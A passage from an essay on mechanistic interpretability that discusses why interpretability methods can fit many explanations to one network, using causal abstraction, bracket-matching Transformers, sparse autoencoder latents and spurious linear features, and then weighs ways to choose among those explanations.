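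| Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer | Almost certain for a Transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding |
| At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output | Seems to hold in practice, though an output layer can break it |
| The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order | Likely for large models and reasonable algorithms |
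| The network solves the task | True of most networks that people want to explain |

The result depends mainly on the second assumption, that every input has its own activation. A complicated enough translation can then use the activation as a label for the input. After a swap, the translated variables still identify the inputs they came from, so the translation back can map them to an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm would give. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. This works regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

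Sutter and colleagues showed that a translation can also learn to do this in practice. They used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other person. With a nonlinear translation, Pythia models matched this algorithm on 100% of swaps even when their weights were random. Models with random weights can't do the task, so the translation must have supplied the solution, as a powerful probe can.

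The theorem proves that a suitable translation exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data. The learned translation failed when tested on names that had not appeared in training. On another task, Sutter and colleagues couldn't get one of their three algorithms much above 50%, apparently because their translation was still too simple.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an earlier version of this problem in the 1980s and 1990s. They argued that almost any object carries out almost any computation if any mapping from physical states to computational ones is allowed. Many replied that the mapping must also preserve cause and effect. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) acknowledge that the new theorem is a stronger version of the argument, because its mappings preserve cause and effect.

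### Brackets without a visible stack

A network's parts may also look meaningless in isolation even when we know exactly what the network has to do. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied strings of brackets, in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. After "[()", the only closing bracket that can follow is "]". Programmers solve this with a stack, a list of the brackets still open, with the latest on top. We might expect an attention head to do something similar by attending to the latest open bracket.

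Wen and colleagues considered Transformers with two layers, in which the first layer records each bracket's type and how deeply it is nested. They proved that such a network can make the best possible predictions for strings of any length only if each matched pair of brackets cancels out in the second layer. The proof inserts $\beta$ copies of a matched pair into a string. After normalization, the output of the attention block is

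$$\frac{p+\beta e}{\lVert p+\beta e\rVert}$$

where $p$ comes from the original string and $e$ is whatever each inserted pair leaves behind. If $e$ is not zero, this approaches $e/\lVert e\rVert$ as $\beta$ grows, and all trace of the original string disappears. But the network still needs to know which bracket in the original string is open. So $e$ has to be zero.

This condition allows many attention patterns, including one in which a head attends equally to every token. The values of matched brackets then cancel in the average, leaving only those of the unclosed brackets, and the MLP block can pick out the most deeply nested one. An attention map of this network would be evenly shaded, with no sign of brackets or nesting.

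Training doesn't seem to favor the readable solution. Wen and colleagues trained networks from 40 random starting points, and every network they tested predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. On one string, the average squared difference between two networks' attention patterns was 2.2 to 2.3, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Fixing the first layer in advance reduced the difference to 0.24, so some of the variation came from that layer.

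They also proved that a single weight matrix may not show what a Transformer does. Whichever matrix you choose, you can delete different weights from a large random Transformer to get two networks that share that matrix but do different things.

These results show that someone who sees only an attention map or a single matrix can't tell which solution a network has learned. They don't show that any one network has several explanations, because they compare different networks. Looking at the whole network worked better. When Wen and colleagues added a training penalty that encouraged matched pairs to cancel, the networks became more accurate on strings about 16 times as long as their training strings.

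### Are meanings built from features?

Philosophers of language have a related dispute about what SAEs reveal. According to holism, a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, since they place words with similar meanings close together. SAEs suggest the different view that a word's meaning is a combination of more basic parts. "King" might consist of "male", "royal" and "leader", however close it is to "queen".

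Grindrod (2026) defends holism in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. An SAE rebuilds activations by adding latents together, but this doesn't make the latents parts of a meaning. If we printed every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten strips, we could rebuild many words from shared strips, but we would learn nothing from the strips about what the words mean.

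A more serious problem for the view that latents are basic meanings is what the latents respond to. In the phrase "growing grim about the mouth", from the opening of *Moby-Dick*, only four latents in one SAE contribute noticeably at "growing". One responds to forms of "grow", and already contains nearly all of the word's meaning. The remaining three respond to words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs about the body. Other latents respond to things like air conditioning or legal citations, which are unlikely building blocks for other meanings. Grindrod adds that an SAE with tens of millions of latents has more latents than the model has words, so nothing forces it to find a small basic vocabulary.

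Grindrod therefore treats latents as further items in the same web of similarities, alongside words. This requires latents to be separate items that one could count, but directions form a continuum, so another direction always lies between any two. Grindrod answers that most of these directions mean nothing, since we wouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning.

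This is a good argument against treating today's latents as atoms of meaning. It is a weaker argument against the existence of such atoms, because an SAE can miss or merge them. Peng and colleagues' finding that a general latent can reappear in a larger SAE also counts against the assumption that adding latents always makes them narrower.

I also doubt that activations alone could settle the dispute. We can calculate the distances between all the words' vectors from their components, and we can use those distances to reconstruct the whole arrangement, apart from how it is rotated, reflected or shifted. The two descriptions therefore contain almost the same information. To choose between them, we would have to know which better describes what later layers respond to.

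### Is there a short explanation to find?

All of this assumes that a network has at least one explanation short enough to understand. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists this among the working assumptions of mechanistic interpretability.

The argument against a short, complete explanation of a language model is that the model's predictions depend on a vast number of facts, names, idioms and exceptions, most of which don't follow from any rule. An explanation that accounted for all of them would have to include them, so it couldn't be short. Méloux and colleagues mention another obstacle. Some questions about circuits are so computationally hard that there may be no efficient way to answer them exactly.

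This argument seems right about whole models, and the fact that a large model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons for one token supports it. The argument is much weaker for particular abilities. A model that had memorized a separate answer for each addition problem it was trained on would need a long explanation, but it would fail on new problems. A model that solves problems it has never seen must be using some regularity, and a regularity can have a short description. Geiger and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalize when general methods replace memorized answers.

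An algorithm that describes what a model computes will usually have exceptions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore considers approximate causal abstraction the realistic aim for large models. More algorithms will meet this looser standard, so it is easier for two different explanations to fit the same model.

### How to choose

Researchers can exclude the most contrived explanations by allowing only simple mappings. In the experiments with Juana and Kristi, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task. But linear mappings, like linear probes, miss whatever a model encodes nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no proven case of nonlinear encoding in a large pretrained language model, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do encode symbols this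 way.

Linear mappings can also give false positives. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched Pythia-1B for a feature that makes verbs singular after "man" and plural after "woman". They found a linear mapping that appeared to confirm this rule, although no competent model of English follows it.

Suppose one direction in the model records gender and another controls whether the verb is singular or plural. "Man" might have the coordinates (−2, −1) and "woman" (2, −1), where a negative second number means a singular verb. If we replace the part of the "man" activation along the diagonal (1, 1) with the same part of the "woman" activation, "man" moves to (0, 1) and the verb becomes plural. This happens because the mapping has joined two directions that the model never connects.

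A false feature is more likely to mislead researchers when it sounds plausible. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues found a linear mapping for carrying the 1 in addition. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the lack of one in 18 + 11 should make the model answer 81 instead of 91, and swaps of this kind usually worked. But when they deleted the two dimensions involved, accuracy on ordinary addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model may have compensated for the loss, but the simpler explanation is that it doesn't normally use those dimensions to carry. Researchers who find a feature by swapping should therefore also check what happens when they remove it.

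Another approach is to require an explanation to make correct predictions about new inputs. Nonlinear translations failed this test when the names changed. Geiger and colleagues argue that this test matters more than any fixed rule about mappings, because people usually want an explanation so they can predict what a system will do next. They cite a study in which linear mappings helped to predict whether a model would correctly answer unfamiliar versions of a question. For example, if the model had learned to check whether a price lies between two numbers, the new question might give the price in Turkish lira. More than one explanation can still pass the test, since two explanations may agree on every new input tested.

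Some researchers don't think we have to choose a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Two explanations can also describe a network at different levels of detail. For example, "The model finds the subject and copies its number" and a list of the hundred neurons involved could both be true accounts of how a model processes "The keys to the cabinet are on the table".

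This position is reasonable as long as the explanations predict the same behavior. Suppose instead that in one explanation the model copies the subject's number, and in another it looks for a noun ending in "s". Both predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and both might pass every swap on similar sentences. They make different predictions for "The children near the cabinet", so a researcher can use that phrase to test them.
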